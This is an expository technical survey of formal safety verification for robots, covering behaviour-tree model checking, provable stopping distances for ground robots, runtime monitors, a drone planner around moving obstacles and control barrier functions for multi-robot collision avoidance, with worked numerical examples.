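A state in this model contains the values of the variables and the free choices within a tick, but no record of individual nodes. A large tree with few variables is therefore easy to check. Serbinowska and colleagues showed this with an artificial tree of 2,055 nodes, whose model has only 8,200 possible states. They tested properties in linear temporal logic, which describes what happens in every run, and in computation tree logic, which can also describe what remains possible. For example, computation tree logic can express that a drone moving at random is always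 able to reach its goal, even though it may never do so. On the largest tree, the linear temporal logic check took 153.65 seconds and the computation tree logic check took 2.24 seconds. With the step-by-step method, the model already had about 2^227 possible states at 263 nodes, and the check failed to finish within five minutes at 519 nodes.

The number of nodes is thus a poor guide to what the tool can handle. Ingrand's drone tree has fewer than 40 nodes, but the model also includes the drone's position on a 61-by-61 grid and 81 possible heights. The height check on this model took far longer than the 2.24-second check on the tree of 2,055 nodes.

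Assuming that the environment doesn't change during a tick is reasonable if ticks are short. At ten ticks a second, a change that occurs just after a condition is checked goes unnoticed for about a tenth of a second. This delay hardly matters when checking a battery's charge, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 15 centimetres in that time.

### Low power against a storm

A tree that follows its ranking correctly can still endanger the robot if two safety needs conflict. Serbinowska et al. and the LAAS comparison both examine a Mars rover whose tree has a selector at the root and three sequences below it. If power is low, the rover unfolds its solar panels. Otherwise, it hibernates if there is a storm, and collects and sends data if there isn't.

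BehaVerify found that the rover does not always hibernate when there is a storm. If power is low during a storm, the first sequence unfolds the panels and returns success, so the selector never reaches hibernation. LAAS checked the danger more directly, by testing whether the panels can be unfolded during a storm. They can if the tree runs in a loop, as a rover's tree would, but not if it runs only once.

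Swapping the two branches would satisfy the property about hibernation, but a rover that hibernates on a nearly empty battery might not survive a long storm. The designer could instead add a branch for low power during a storm, or make the rover recharge earlier so that this rarely happens. Model checking can find the conflict and test each solution, but someone has to decide whether torn panels or an empty battery is worse. A behaviour tree forces that decision because only one branch can be leftmost, whereas the Robot Needs Hierarchy puts some needs on the same level.

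### A neural network inside the tree

Some behaviour trees contain actions that nobody programmed by hand. Serbinowska and colleagues tested a drone that flies to a series of randomly assigned goals on a 10 by 10 grid with obstacles in 22 squares. A neural network replaces the usual route-finding algorithm. It receives the coordinates of the drone and the goal, and chooses one of four directions or no move.

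Four coordinates with ten values each give 10,000 possible inputs. BehaVerify ran the network on all of them and stored the outputs in a table, which replaced the network in the model. The results are therefore exact for this network on this grid.

Serbinowska and colleagues compared two networks, one with 100% accuracy on its training data and one with 99.95%. For each network, the model checker proved in less than a second that the drone never enters a square with an obstacle. It also checked whether the drone always eventually reaches its goal, unless the goal is on an obstacle. This was true only for the network with 100% accuracy. With the other, the drone could reach a position where the network kept selecting a move that made no progress, so the drone stopped and never reached its goal.

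If the training data covered all 10,000 inputs, an accuracy of 99.95% would mean five wrong answers. One wrong "no move" is enough to trap the drone, because the drone stays in place and the network gets the same input at the next tick. Checking the network alone would not reveal this, because "no move" is harmless unless it repeats forever.

This method is limited by the number of possible inputs, and hardly at all by the size of the network. A grid of 100 by 100 squares would need a table with 100 million rows. Adding a second drone's position on the small grid would raise the number of rows from 10,000 to a million. BehaVerify can also encode a network as formulas, which avoids the table. *On Behavior Trees and their Verification*, a Vanderbilt University thesis about the tool, reports verifying a tree with five networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, for a simplified version of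 an aircraft collision avoidance system.

### When a safety branch protects the rest of the tree

Colledanchise and Ögren's *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) gives a theorem with conditions under which a safety branch keeps a robot safe, whatever the branch to its right does. Engineers can use this theorem instead of checking each tree separately.

The theorem treats everything relevant about the robot, such as its position and speed, as a point x that moves a certain distance at each time step. O is the set of states to avoid, such as crashes. S is the set of states in which the safety branch returns success and hands over control. I is a set of states from which the safety branch can rescue the robot. The branch is "safeguarding" with a margin d if it meets three conditions:

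- If the robot starts in I, the branch never lets it enter O.
- From I, the branch brings the robot to S within a limited time.
- Every reachable state that lies outside S, but no further than d from it, belongs to I.

If the other branch never moves the state by d or more in one step, then a sequence with the safety branch first is safe from any starting point in I. While the safety branch is in control, the robot is safe by the first condition. When the robot reaches S, the other branch takes over. If that branch leads the robot out of S, the first state outside is less than d away from S, so it belongs to I, and the safety branch takes control again before the robot can reach O.

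Colledanchise and Ögren illustrate this with a drone whose first branch, the safety branch, keeps it above 1,000 feet. If the mission branch can lower the drone by at most 30 feet per step, the drone is still above 970 feet when the safety branch takes over. The safety branch must be able to recover from there at every speed the drone might have, because speed is part of the state. A drone hovering at 980 feet is much easier to save than one diving.

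The theorem would not have protected Ingrand's drone. It defines a tree's action and result as depending only on the current state, so the tree decides again at every step. Ögren and Sprague mention versions with memory as a separate formulation. If a node with memory leaves the other branch in control after the robot has left S, the last step of the proof fails.

Safety again does not guarantee progress. If the drone's task is to inspect something at 900 feet, the mission branch takes it down to 1,000 feet, the safety branch takes it up again, and this can continue forever. Colledanchise and Ögren call rapid switching of this kind "chattering". They show that a sequence of two branches reaches its goal in limited time if each branch does so on its own and the second never takes the robot out of the region where the first returns success. For example, a robot that has to open a door and walk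 through it must not knock the door shut on the way. The time limit for the sequence is the sum of the two branches' limits.

In *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, Sprague and Ögren (2018) extend these results to a tree with three branches: an emergency controller; a conventional controller, proven to reach the goal, which takes over if the task takes too long; and a neural network, which is in control the rest of the time. Under their conditions, the whole tree is safe and reaches its goal in limited time, even if the network is unreliable. They need to know little about the network beyond how far it can move the state in one step, whereas BehaVerify's table requires every output the network can produce.

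One of their conditions is hard to satisfy: the emergency controller must hand over exactly where the conventional controller can finish the task. They relax it by using two regions, one inside the other. The emergency controller takes control when the robot leaves the larger region and gives it up only when the robot is back in the smaller one. This also requires memory, because the program must record that the emergency controller is in control. Here the memory prolongs the safety behaviour, while in Ingrand's tree it prolonged the flight to the charging station.

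Sprague and Ögren tested the design in simulation on a standard control problem, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. They measured effort by adding up the force the controller applied over time. The network alone used 3.73 newton-seconds, close to the optimum of 3.70, but came without a guarantee. The conventional controller used 8.40. The combined tree used 4.48, about 20% more than the network alone, and kept the guarantees of safety and arrival.

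Engineers can also prove safety for a particular tree with an invariant. *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B* (2022) does this in Event-B, a formal method based on proof, for a robot that starts ten metres from a wall and must not get too close. The tree has only one sequence, one condition and one action, but the condition still has to account for the robot's next move. If the robot moves one metre per tick and must stay at least one metre from the wall, the condition must stop it whenever it is less than two metres away.

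These results are harder to apply when a second robot moves nearby. Colledanchise and Ögren allow two branches to run in parallel only if they control separate parts of the state. Each drone controls its own position, but whether they collide depends on both positions. If each drone can move one metre per step, the gap between them can shrink by two metres per step, so a margin based on one drone's movement is too small. Even a larger margin is not enough, because the other drone may keep approaching while the first backs away. Proving that the safety branch works therefore requires an assumption about what the other drone does.

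Model checking could examine both trees together without such an assumption. Ingrand notes that nothing prevents several trees from running at once, but thinks the combined model would probably be too large to verify.

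## Proving that a ground robot can stop in time

A safety branch can protect a robot only if it takes over while there is still room to stop. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) calculates how much room a wheeled robot needs and proves with the theorem prover KeYmaera that this is enough. The proofs use symbols for speed, braking power and reaction time, so the results hold for both slow and fast robots.

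### Decisions and motion in one model

A robot's program makes decisions at separate moments, but the robot moves continuously in between. A hybrid model describes both. In the basic model of Mitsch and colleagues, the robot repeats a loop. It first chooses one of three actions:

- It may always brake as hard as it can.
- It may stay where it is if it has already stopped.
- It may accelerate along a new curve if the nearest obstacle is far enough away.

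Differential equations then describe the robot's motion under the chosen action for at most one control cycle, after which the robot must choose again.

The model leaves open whatever the designer does not know or does not want to fix. For example, the obstacle's position is arbitrary, so the result holds for any obstacle, including the nearest one. The choice of curve is also left open, so one proof covers many different control programs.

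Mitsch and colleagues started from the dynamic window algorithm, a widely used method of obstacle avoidance. The algorithm discards every unsafe combination of speed and turning rate, then picks the remaining one that best serves the robot's goal. They left the second step out of their model because, if all the remaining options are safe, the choice among them does not affect safety. The algorithm is a small example of a safety-first hierarchy, since the robot's goal only affects the choice among actions that have passed the safety test.

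To state what they proved, they used differential dynamic logic, a language for statements about hybrid models. If α is a model and G is a property, [α]G means that G is true after every possible run of α, and ⟨α⟩G means that G is true after at least one. The safety theorems have the form

F → [α]G

If the robot starts in a state that satisfies F, such as standing still, then G holds after every possible run. For fixed obstacles, G means that the gap between the robot and the obstacle is greater than zero. A run may end at any moment, even halfway through a control cycle, so the theorem also rules out collisions that happen between the robot's decisions.

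### How much room the robot needs

A robot that drives at speed v and can brake at a rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If it drives at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², it needs one metre.

One metre is not enough if the robot is about to accelerate, because it may not get to decide again until the control cycle is over. If the cycle lasts ε seconds and the robot accelerates at a rate A, it covers εv + Aε²/2 in that time. It then has to brake from the higher speed v + Aε. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the condition in the model. The robot may accelerate only if the gap is greater than

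v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

With an acceleration of 1 m/s² and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the robot covers 0.205 metres before its next decision. By then it is moving at 2.1 m/s and needs another 1.1025 metres to stop, so it needs a total gap of 1.3075 metres.

If the obstacle can move, the robot also has to allow for the distance the obstacle covers in the meantime. The robot takes up to 0.1 seconds to react and 1.05 seconds to brake. An obstacle approaching at 1 metre per second covers 1.15 metres in those 1.15 seconds, which raises the required gap to 2.4575 metres. In general, for obstacles with a top speed of V, the gap must be greater than

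v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The invariant in the proof for fixed obstacles is that the gap is always greater than v²/(2b), the distance the robot needs to stop from its current speed. Braking preserves this because the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, and standing still changes neither. If the example robot starts a cycle with a gap of just over 1.3075 metres and accelerates, it ends the cycle with just over 1.1025 metres, which is enough to stop from its new speed. It then has to brake.

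Curved paths complicate the proof, so Mitsch and colleagues replaced the robot's exact path with a square around its last position that the robot cannot leave in the time available. This simplifies the arithmetic but makes the robot overcautious, because the model takes the larger of the gaps along the two axes as the distance to an obstacle. An obstacle 1.2 metres ahead and 1.2 metres to the side is 1.7 metres away but counts as 1.2, so the example robot is not allowed to accelerate even if the obstacle is stationary.

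Refined models in the same paper remove some of this caution. One of them tests the acceleration the robot intends to use instead of the maximum. Suppose the example robot is 2.4 metres from a moving obstacle. It has to brake with full force in the basic model, but may keep its speed in the refined one because that requires only 2.3 metres.

The formulas also give a robot's maximum safe speed in a given space. Mitsch and colleagues consider a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², with a cycle of 0.05 seconds. When the nearest obstacle is 1.25 metres away, as in a corridor, the robot may drive at 1.48 m/s if obstacles are fixed, but only at 0.77 m/s if they can move at 1 m/s. At a door, with 25 centimetres to spare, these limits fall to 0.61 and 0.12 m/s. Another of their robots has stronger brakes but a slower cycle and faster obstacles around it. It needs 42 centimetres to spare before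 it can start moving, so it never goes through the door.

The paper's table of safe distances for moving obstacles mistakenly repeats the figures for fixed ones. For the robot with the 0.05-second cycle, driving at 1 metre per second, it lists 0.61 metres, but the formula gives 1.70. The error doesn't affect the theorem, but an engineer who used the table's figure would leave the robot little more than a third of the distance it needs.

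### Four levels of safety

No robot can prevent every collision, since something may run into it while it stands in a corner. Mitsch and colleagues therefore define safety by what the robot is responsible for. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer had already proved passive friendly safety in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (2013), and the later paper adds a level called passive orientation safety. The distances below are for the example robot. Obstacles move at up to 1 metre per second in every row except the first. For passive friendly safety, they also brake at 2 m/s² and react within 0.1 seconds.

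| Level | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles | Gap needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle. | They never move. | 1.31 m |
| Passive safety | It never touches an obstacle while it is moving. | They have a known top speed. | 2.46 m |
| Passive friendly safety | It is passively safe and, when it stops, leaves obstacles enough room to stop too. | They have a known top speed, minimum braking power and maximum reaction time. | 2.81 m |
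| Passive orientation safety | While moving, it touches only obstacles that were not visible when it chose its curve, and it can stop within the area it could see. | They have a known top speed, and those it cannot see keep out of its way. | 2.46 m to visible obstacles, and 1.31 m of visible path |

"Passive safety" means something different here than in Farrell and colleagues' workshop report, where it describes systems that stay safe as long as they do nothing.

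If all robots are passively safe and their assumptions about speed are correct, they never collide with each other. Any collision would involve at least one moving robot, and each robot is guaranteed not to collide while it is moving. In this case, safety proofs for individual robots also establish joint safety.

The inference fails when robots follow different safety levels. Suppose robot A is passively safe and robot B has passive orientation safety. B drives along an aisle at 2 m/s. A gets B's position from the warehouse's ceiling cameras, but a shelf hides A from B. A rolls out from behind the shelf and stops, and is standing 80 centimetres ahead when B first detects it. B brakes immediately at 2 m/s², but needs a metre to stop and hits A at about 0.9 m/s. Both robots still meet their specifications, because A had stopped before the contact and was not visible when B chose its curve.

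Passive friendly safety would have prevented this collision, because it forbids A to stop so close to B. A robot with this level of safety has to leave a gap greater than

V²/(2bₒ) + τV

where V is the other robot's top speed, bₒ is the weakest braking it may have and τ is the longest time it may take to react. If B has a top speed of 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 seconds, A must leave it more than 1.2 metres.

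A needs reliable information about B's brakes and reactions to calculate this distance. If B's tyres are wet and it brakes at only 1 m/s², it needs 2.2 metres to stop. With a gap of 1.2 metres, it would hit A at about 1.4 m/s. Even with correct figures, Mitsch and colleagues prove only that B has at least one way to stop without a collision (a statement of the ⟨α⟩ kind), not that B will use it.

Robots that assume little about each other also need larger gaps between them. When two of the example robots approach each other at 2 metres per second, each has to assume that the other will keep coming, so each needs a gap of 3.61 metres before it may accelerate. If each could rely on the other to brake, 2.62 metres would be enough, which is two stopping distances of 1.31 metres. Pairwise collision constraints use such agreements between robots.

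Passively safe robots can also stop in front of each other and stay there. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved some liveness properties, but under narrower conditions. One theorem shows that a robot on a straight lane without obstacles can reach a waypoint and stop there if it approaches slowly enough for the size of the target area. At 0.5 metres per second, the example robot needs an area more than 11 centimetres long. Another theorem shows that a robot can get across an intersection while an obstacle crosses its path, provided the obstacle never drops below a minimum speed, because it could otherwise stop in the intersection and never leave.

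### Sensor errors, weak brakes and manual work

Real robots do not know exactly where they are or how fast they are going, and their brakes do not always deliver what the program requests. Mitsch and colleagues extended the model of passive safety to each of these errors and proved a separate theorem for each. They treat an error as a range with fixed limits, and the robot plans for the worst value in that range:

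- If its measured position may be off by up to 10 centimetres, the example robot adds 10 centimetres to the gap, which becomes 2.56 metres.
- If its measured speed may be off by up to 0.1 metres per second, it calculates as if it were driving at 2.1 metres per second, and needs 2.63 metres.
- If its brakes may deliver only half their normal force, it needs 4.61 metres.

Weak brakes matter so much because they increase both the robot's stopping distance and the time the obstacle has to approach. In the model, the robot may accelerate at full power on good ground and then reach a slippery patch just as it has to brake.

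The limits can also come from statistics, such as a range that contains 95% of the measured errors, but the result is then a probability of safety instead of a guarantee. The theorem about speed errors assumes that the robot can still tell for certain when it has stopped.

Two more extensions make the obstacles more realistic. The first lets obstacles change course at any time, not only when the robot makes a decision. The second allows any number of obstacles, each with its own top speed, so the robot does not have to treat a parked cart like a running person. This second extension uses a version of the logic that can describe any number of objects, which also works for proofs about any number of cars. The theorem still covers one robot surrounded by obstacles and does not show that a team completes its work.

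KeYmaera carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically. Most of the manual steps were simple arithmetic, such as reducing the number of terms in a formula. The 85% figure overstates how automatic the proofs were, because it counts all steps equally. People had to supply the invariants, which Mitsch and colleagues call crucial, and KeYmaera could not have carried out the automatic steps without them. The proofs also needed invariants for the continuous motion, such as the square that the robot cannot leave.

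### Comparing the model with the robot

A theorem about a robot that can brake at 2 m/s² does not apply to one that can brake at only 1.5 m/s² because its brakes have worn. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduced a way to derive runtime monitors from a verified model to detect such mismatches.

The monitor takes the measurements from the previous and current samples and tests whether at least one run of the model's loop could have led from the old values to the new ones. If none could, the robot's behaviour does not fit the model, and the robot switches to a safe action, usually braking.

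Running the model would be too slow, because it contains differential equations and free choices. The theorem prover therefore converts the question into ordinary arithmetic beforehand and proves that the conversion is correct. For the passive safety model, the resulting formula first tests whether the obstacle is within its speed limit, then whether the program's decision matches one of the three permitted actions. If the program decides to accelerate when the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and an obstacle is 2.3 metres away, the decision fails because the required distance is 2.4575 metres. The monitor rejects the decision whatever software produced it, even a neural network.

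A monitor for the physical part of the model can detect worn brakes. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, the example robot should have slowed from 2.0 to 1.8 metres per second. If it is still moving at 1.95, even after allowing for measurement error, its speed does not match any run of the model.

This resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simple verified controller takes over from an advanced one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs in that its monitors are themselves proved correct and test the whole model rather than just the controller's decisions. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of their state.

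Even a monitor that correctly detects when the proof no longer applies may do so too late to prevent a collision. Suppose the example robot is driving at 2 metres per second with a gap of 2.5 metres, and an obstacle suddenly approaches at 3 metres per second instead of the permitted 1. Even if the robot notices at once and brakes fully, they collide after about 0.56 seconds, with the robot still moving at almost 0.9 metres per second.

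The program that runs on the robot can also differ from the verified model. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) narrowed this gap in *VeriPhy* by generating an executable controller from a verified model, with proofs in three different provers. The physical environment may still differ from the model, so monitors check for a mismatch during operation. The researchers tried the controller and monitors on ordinary commercial robot hardware.

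### A drone that plans around moving obstacles

Passive safety is less useful for a drone than for a ground robot, because hovering in someone's way may be as dangerous as flying. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner from MIT that aims to avoid all contact, including when the drone has stopped. The planner's guarantee lasts only as long as the current plan.

SANDO divides the planned flight into short pieces. For each piece, it enlarges every moving obstacle by the farthest distance the obstacle could have travelled by the end of that piece. If the obstacle's top speed is 1 metre per second and each piece lasts 0.2 seconds, the obstacle grows by 20 centimetres in every direction for the first piece and by 1 metre for the fifth. SANDO then looks for a path through the remaining free space. Each piece of the path is a curve that stays within the region spanned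 by four control points. If these points lie in a convex free region, the whole curve does too, so the drone is safe throughout that piece.

Enlarging obstacles gradually leaves much more room than using the full metre from the start. In simulations with 200 obstacles, SANDO reached its goal in all ten runs. A version that used the largest size throughout succeeded in only three.

Kondo and colleagues list a limit on obstacle speed as SANDO's condition in a table comparing planners. An obstacle that exceeds this limit can leave its enlarged region and enter the drone's path. Their theorem also requires that the error in an obstacle's estimated position stay within a known limit, that the estimated size not be too small, and that the drone follow its planned path exactly. Any moving obstacle that the drone is not yet tracking must be entirely in space the drone has not yet observed.

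The first set of simulations with moving obstacles satisfied these conditions by design. SANDO received the true position of every obstacle, and Kondo and colleagues set the speed limits to cover the obstacles' actual top speeds. They ran ten simulations each with 50, 100 and 200 obstacles, about two thirds of them moving. SANDO reached the goal without a collision in all 30 runs, while the best competing planner did so in eight of ten runs in the hardest setting.

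When SANDO had to find the obstacles with a simulated depth camera, its best success rates fell to 80%, 60% and 40%, although the obstacles were no faster than before. The main cause of the collisions was that SANDO recognised some obstacles only when they were already close. The theorem does not cover an obstacle that the camera has seen but the software has not yet identified as moving, because such an obstacle is neither tracked nor hidden in unobserved space. Better brakes or a more cautious speed limit would not fix this, because the planner does not apply the limit to an obstacle it treats as static.

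Kondo and colleagues also flew a real drone that did all its sensing and planning on board. It completed twelve flights among moving obstacles without a collision. Four flights had a single obstacle, in one case a person walking about at random, and eight had five obstacles on wheeled platforms. The platforms moved at about 0.5 metres per second, and the planner assumed a maximum obstacle speed of 0.6, which is less than half of ordinary walking pace.

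The measurements show that the theorem's other conditions did not hold. SANDO allowed for position errors of up to 30 centimetres, but the average error was about 30 centimetres for the single platforms and 43 for the walking person. The drone also strayed from its planned path, typically by 21 to 57 centimetres depending on the flight. Kondo and colleagues conclude that the guarantee "does not strictly hold on hardware". A summary in *MIT's drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones* (Kardoudi, 2026), an article on the technology site New Atlas, nevertheless describes the system as "guaranteeing collision avoidance".

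In one flight, SANDO recognised an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before the drone came closest to it. Over the next 2.5 seconds, 78% of its attempts to find a new path failed, and the drone continued on its previous plan. The drone's own estimates implied that it would touch the obstacle, but they were wrong and it did not. In the four flights where external cameras measured the distance, the drone's centre always stayed at least 1.33 metres from the obstacle's, so there was some margin in practice. But twelve flights are too few to establish a low collision rate. Even if each flight had a 20% chance of a collision, twelve flights in a row would avoid one about 7% of the time.

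SANDO also cannot guarantee that it will find another path when the current one runs out. If it finds none, the drone hovers, and an obstacle may hit it. The ground robot's proof has no such time limit, because the robot can always brake, and collisions after it has stopped do not violate passive safety.

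## A collision filter shared by a team of mobile robots

Robots that all run the same safety program can rely on each other to brake, so they need less space between them. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) presents such a program. An ordinary controller first calculates the best acceleration for the robot's task, ignoring collisions. A filter then passes this command on unchanged unless it would leave two robots too little room to avoid each other. In that case, the filter substitutes the command closest to the original that leaves enough room.

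The filter is a kind of override, but it adjusts the task controller's command instead of handing the robot over to a second controller. In Inside Science's *Teams Of Robots Coordinate Tight, Crash-less Maneuvers* (2016), Egerstedt explains that this approach is needed because a collision is always possible among a hundred robots, so conventional safety programs take over constantly and the robots stop working.

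### Measuring how much room is left

A control barrier function, h, assigns a number to every state of the team, including the robots' positions and velocities. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. To keep h from becoming negative, Wang and colleagues require every command to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh³

The inequality allows h to fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero. Even if h always falls as fast as allowed, it follows the curve h₀/√(1 + 2γh₀²t), which approaches zero without reaching it, so h ≥ 0 is an invariant. The designer chooses the positive number γ, and a larger γ makes the filter intervene later.

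For two robots i and j, the function is

h = √(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)(d − Dₛ)) − c

Here d is the distance between the robots, Dₛ is the minimum separation, αᵢ and αⱼ are the robots' maximum accelerations, and c is the closing speed, the rate at which d is shrinking. The square root is the highest closing speed at which the robots can still stay at least Dₛ apart if both brake fully. The function h is that speed minus c. Sideways motion does not count towards c, so robots may circle each other at close range.

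Suppose two robots approach head-on at 2 metres per second each, and each can brake at 2 m/s². Their closing speed is 4 metres per second and their combined braking is 4 m/s², so they need 4²/(2 × 4) = 2 metres plus the minimum separation. With a minimum separation of 0.5 metres and γ = 1, the filter treats robots that are still driving at full speed as follows:

| Distance | h | What the filter requires |
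|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 1.66 m/s | No braking |
| 3.5 m | 0.90 m/s | At least 2.54 m/s² of braking between them |
| 2.5 m | 0 | 4 m/s², which is full braking by both |

The filter first intervenes when the robots are about 4.2 metres apart. With γ = 10, it would wait until 3.3 metres.

These distances, unlike those of Mitsch and colleagues, leave out reaction time because the theorem assumes the command satisfies the inequality at every instant. If the filter updates ten times a second, the example robots can come 40 centimetres closer between updates, so the engineer has to add a margin.

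### The nearest permitted command

For each pair of robots, the inequality becomes a linear condition on their accelerations. In the central version of the filter, one computer collects the states of all the robots and chooses the accelerations u that minimise

Σ‖uᵢ − ûᵢ‖²

where ûᵢ is the acceleration that robot i's task controller requested. The solution must satisfy the condition for every pair and respect every robot's acceleration limit. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves in milliseconds. If the example robots are 3.5 metres apart and both controllers request a constant speed, the solution is for each robot to brake at 1.27 m/s². If robot A's controller requests an acceleration of 1 m/s² instead, A brakes at 0.77 m/s² and B at 1.77, so the filter changes both commands by the same amount.

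Wang and colleagues prove that a team that starts in the safe set stays there as long as its commands satisfy all the pairwise conditions. The theorem is about the whole team's state, so it establishes joint safety directly. The proof does not depend on the task controller, so engineers can replace the controller without a new proof. Like the dynamic window algorithm, the filter is a safety-first hierarchy with two levels, because the task affects only the choice among permitted commands.

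In the decentralised version, each robot calculates only its own acceleration and considers only nearby robots. If the example robots never exceed 2 metres per second, "nearby" means within 5 metres. Wang and colleagues prove that robots farther apart satisfy the pairwise condition whatever they do. On a laptop, one update for a team of 100 took 238 milliseconds with the central version and 8 milliseconds per robot with the decentralised one.

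Decentralisation makes the robots more cautious. At 3.5 metres, each of the example robots must brake at 1.27 m/s² even if the other is about to brake at 2 m/s², because neither knows what the other will do. Wang and colleagues simulated 20 robots swapping places across a circle. With the central version, the robots had left the crowded centre by step 1,000, while the corresponding snapshot for the decentralised version comes from step 5,000.

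### Who has to give way

For each pair of robots, the decentralised filter divides responsibility for avoiding a collision in proportion to their acceleration limits, so robot i's share is αᵢ/(αᵢ + αⱼ). Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, tested such splits with three small Khepera robots, limited to 2 m/s², and a larger Magellan robot, limited to 0.5 m/s². Between a Khepera and the Magellan, the Khepera has 80% of the responsibility. When the four robots swapped places across a rectangle, the small ones turned aside and the large one kept going.

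A robot may not know its neighbour's limit. The 2016 paper proves that an underestimate is safe, so each robot can start with a low guess and raise it when it sees the neighbour accelerate harder. But the estimate never falls, so if the neighbour's brakes wear out after the estimate has reached the neighbour's limit, the estimate becomes too high and the proof no longer applies.

*Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) makes just one robot in each pair responsible for the pair's constraint, instead of having both share it. It proves that the team remains free of collisions if that robot's estimate of the other's acceleration is conservative.

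If B does not run the filter, A has to avoid it alone. Wang and colleagues' formula for this case treats B as an obstacle moving at constant velocity and counts only A's acceleration. The example robots then need 4 metres, twice as much as before, plus the minimum separation. A also needs free space behind it, because it has to stop and then back away at 2 metres per second to match B's speed.

A must also know that B is not cooperating. Suppose A relies on B to brake, and A brakes fully when the robots are 2.5 metres apart. If B keeps going, they come closer than the minimum separation after about 0.6 seconds, while still approaching each other at 2.8 metres per second. Inside Science describes a demonstration in which a large robot kept going regardless and the small ones stayed well away from it.

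### Eight robots trade places

In the main laboratory experiment, eight Khepera robots swapped places in a confined space. Their task controllers ignored possible collisions and sent them straight towards their destinations, which would have brought them together in the middle. The filter began to change their commands as they neared the centre, and after 15 seconds all eight had swapped places without a collision. In a second experiment, five robots drove in formation past fixed obstacles, and the filter changed the formation's shape so that they could get through.

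Inside Science describes a similar test with robots in a square. They circled each other tightly before driving off in opposite directions, and Egerstedt said nobody had told them which way to turn. *The Robotarium* (2016) presents a laboratory that outside researchers can use remotely. The laboratory runs the filter beneath its users' programs, and ten of its robots swapped places in the same way.

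Because the task controllers were designed to cause collisions, these experiments are good evidence that the filter works on real machines. The 2017 paper describes individual runs rather than repeated trials, so the experiments don't establish a collision rate. The theorem also assumes that robots can accelerate in any direction, which wheeled robots can only approximate. The eight robots used a version of the filter that isn't guaranteed to leave them a permitted command.

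### Safe but stuck

The filter can also keep robots safe by stopping all of them. If A and B meet head-on and both task controllers request "straight ahead", the closest permitted command is to stand still. Moving sideways is allowed, but it is no closer to the request, so the optimisation does not select it. Wang and colleagues define a robot as deadlocked when it is standing still and its command is zero, although its task controller requests motion.

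Their remedy makes every robot turn left, so that the robots move clockwise around each other instead of swerving to the same side. If a single constraint blocks a robot, the program adds a push to the left of the requested direction. If two constraints trap it in a corner, the program loosens the left one and tightens the right one. If the robot has no room to manoeuvre, the program leaves it stationary.

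Wang and colleagues prove that the remedy produces a nonzero command whenever there is room. This gets the robot moving but does not guarantee that it reaches its destination. They acknowledge that robots might keep moving forever without making progress (livelock), because the filter has no information about the task controller's goal.

*LIVEPOINT* (2025) tries to prevent deadlocks, without a central computer, by adjusting robots' velocities before they block each other. It proves that exactly one smallest adjustment exists, provided no two robots have identical velocities. Two stopped robots both have zero velocity, so the theorem does not apply once a deadlock has occurred.

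*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) proves both safety and freedom from deadlock, but for a narrower problem. A central controller commands all the robots, which drive along fixed straight corridors that cross in a shared zone. The designer specifies which robot in each pair should preferably yield. These preferences are part of the quantity the controller minimises, so they influence the crossing order but do not fix it. If one robot has preference over all the others and every task controller outputs a forward command from a standstill, the central controller commands at least one robot to move whenever all of them are stationary and the zone is not yet clear.

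Rostomyan and colleagues simulated two robots that started 30 metres from the centre of the crossing and aimed for 3 metres per second. The preferred robot crossed first, but when it broke down 10 metres before the centre, the other crossed instead. If a robot breaks down inside the zone, the other stops safely at the edge but is stuck there. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that every robot obeys its commands. It also rules out only a complete standstill and does not prove that every robot gets across.

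### When no command is permitted

The safety theorem applies only while a permitted command exists. Suppose a robot in an aisle has one robot approaching from the front and another catching up from behind. The constraint for the robot in front may require it to brake, while the constraint for the robot behind requires it to speed up. No acceleration satisfies both, so the optimisation is infeasible, meaning it has no solution. Even when a command satisfies every constraint, it may require more than the motors or brakes can deliver.

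Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, explain why constraints are more likely to conflict in large teams. Each of their drones has three control inputs, but every pair of drones adds a constraint. Seven drones have 21 inputs and 21 constraints, while 50 drones have 150 inputs and 1,225 constraints. Many of these constraints are easy to satisfy because they concern drones that are far apart, so having more constraints than inputs does not make a conflict inevitable.

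In the 2017 paper, Wang and colleagues add an emergency brake: if the optimisation has no solution, the robot brakes as hard as it can. They also define a stricter barrier function that keeps enough distance for both robots to brake to a complete stop. They prove that this keeps the robots safe, but the lemma behind the proof assumes that both robots start braking at the same moment. In practice, one robot may have to brake while its neighbour still has permitted commands and drives on, and the short proof does not discuss this case separately.

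This version intervenes more than the ordinary decentralised one. In a simulation with two robots, it changed the commands for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5. Rostomyan and colleagues also object that emergency braking can cause deadlocks. Their controller always finds a command because it is allowed to violate the safety inequality by a limited amount. They prove that the robots remain safe if the designer calculates the largest possible violation beforehand and enlarges the safety margin to cover it.

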